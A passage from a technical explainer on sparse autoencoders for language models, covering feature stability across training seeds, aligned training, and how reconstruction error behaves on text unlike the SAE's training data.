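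Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared the results with other designs. In the table, a stable feature has a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable feature has one in at most 5%.

| SAE version | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
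|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the TopK SAE were still unstable.

The unstable features contribute little, which limits the damage from instability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable features from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling patterns rather than broader meanings.

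The unstable features from different runs also lie in much the same region of the activation space. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered each of the 20 in only about a quarter of runs, because different SAEs described the plane with different sets of directions. The same could happen in real models, though it may not explain every unstable feature.

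### What survives a change of seed

Suresh and colleagues argue that their energy score is robust to a change of seed because it summarises the whole SAE and can stay the same when individual features change. A method that relies on particular features, such as blocking 20 of them during fine-tuning, lacks this protection, so it is worth repeating with a second SAE trained from a different seed.

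Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to make the individual features more consistent. In ordinary SAEs, the product wᵢ · dᵢ of a feature's encoder row and its decoder column is close to 1 for many features but close to 0 for many others, which tend to be harder to interpret. Aligned training forces the product to be exactly 1 by setting

wᵢ = uᵢ + ((1 − uᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

where uᵢ is a vector that training can change freely. If dᵢ = (1, 0) and uᵢ = (0.4, 0.5), then wᵢ = (1, 0.5). An activation made up only of this feature at strength 3 is (3, 0), and the encoder reads it as 3, before any bias.

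SAEs trained in this way agreed more closely across seeds on Gemma 2 2B. They also reconstructed activations better and had almost no dead features (features that never activate), whereas about 20% of features were dead in ordinary L1 SAEs with 4,096 features. Part of the improvement in agreement may come from removing dead features, because a feature that never activates is unlikely to match one in another SAE. Brzozowski and Chung tested only two fairly small models. They also ran spurious correlation removal, the test that Chanin criticised, in which a classifier is trained on biased data and tested on balanced data. Aligned training scored better at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma only with more than about 110 active features.

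Another approach is to train several SAEs, pool their features, and initialise a new SAE with those that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this gave a more stable dictionary with almost no loss in reconstruction. Even with Matryoshka training, different runs may learn different useful features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

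Features that are stable across seeds are not necessarily reliable on new text. L1 SAEs were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison but among the least sensitive in Tian and colleagues'. Increasing the number of active features is associated with higher sensitivity and less absorption, but it makes TopK SAEs less consistent across seeds.

### Text unlike the SAE's training data

An SAE can also become less accurate overall when the text changes. Typos increased the reconstruction error in Suresh and colleagues' experiments, but the text was unfamiliar to the small language model as well as to the SAE.

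Sometimes an input is out of distribution for the SAE but not for the language model. GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens, but one public set of SAEs for it was trained on passages of only 128 tokens. On longer passages, these SAEs worked normally for about the first 128 tokens, and somewhat further in the later layers. After that, many more features became active and the reconstruction error rose sharply, especially in the early layers. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions also harmed its predictions more at these later positions.

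A high reconstruction error can therefore mean that the text is unfamiliar to the model, or only that it is unfamiliar to the SAE. A developer who used the error as a warning sign could get false alarms on every long document. Training the SAE on text similar in length and kind to what the model will process in use should reduce these false alarms, much as training on chat data helped in the harmful-request study. But developers can't collect examples of unexpected inputs in advance, and robust features would be most useful on those inputs.
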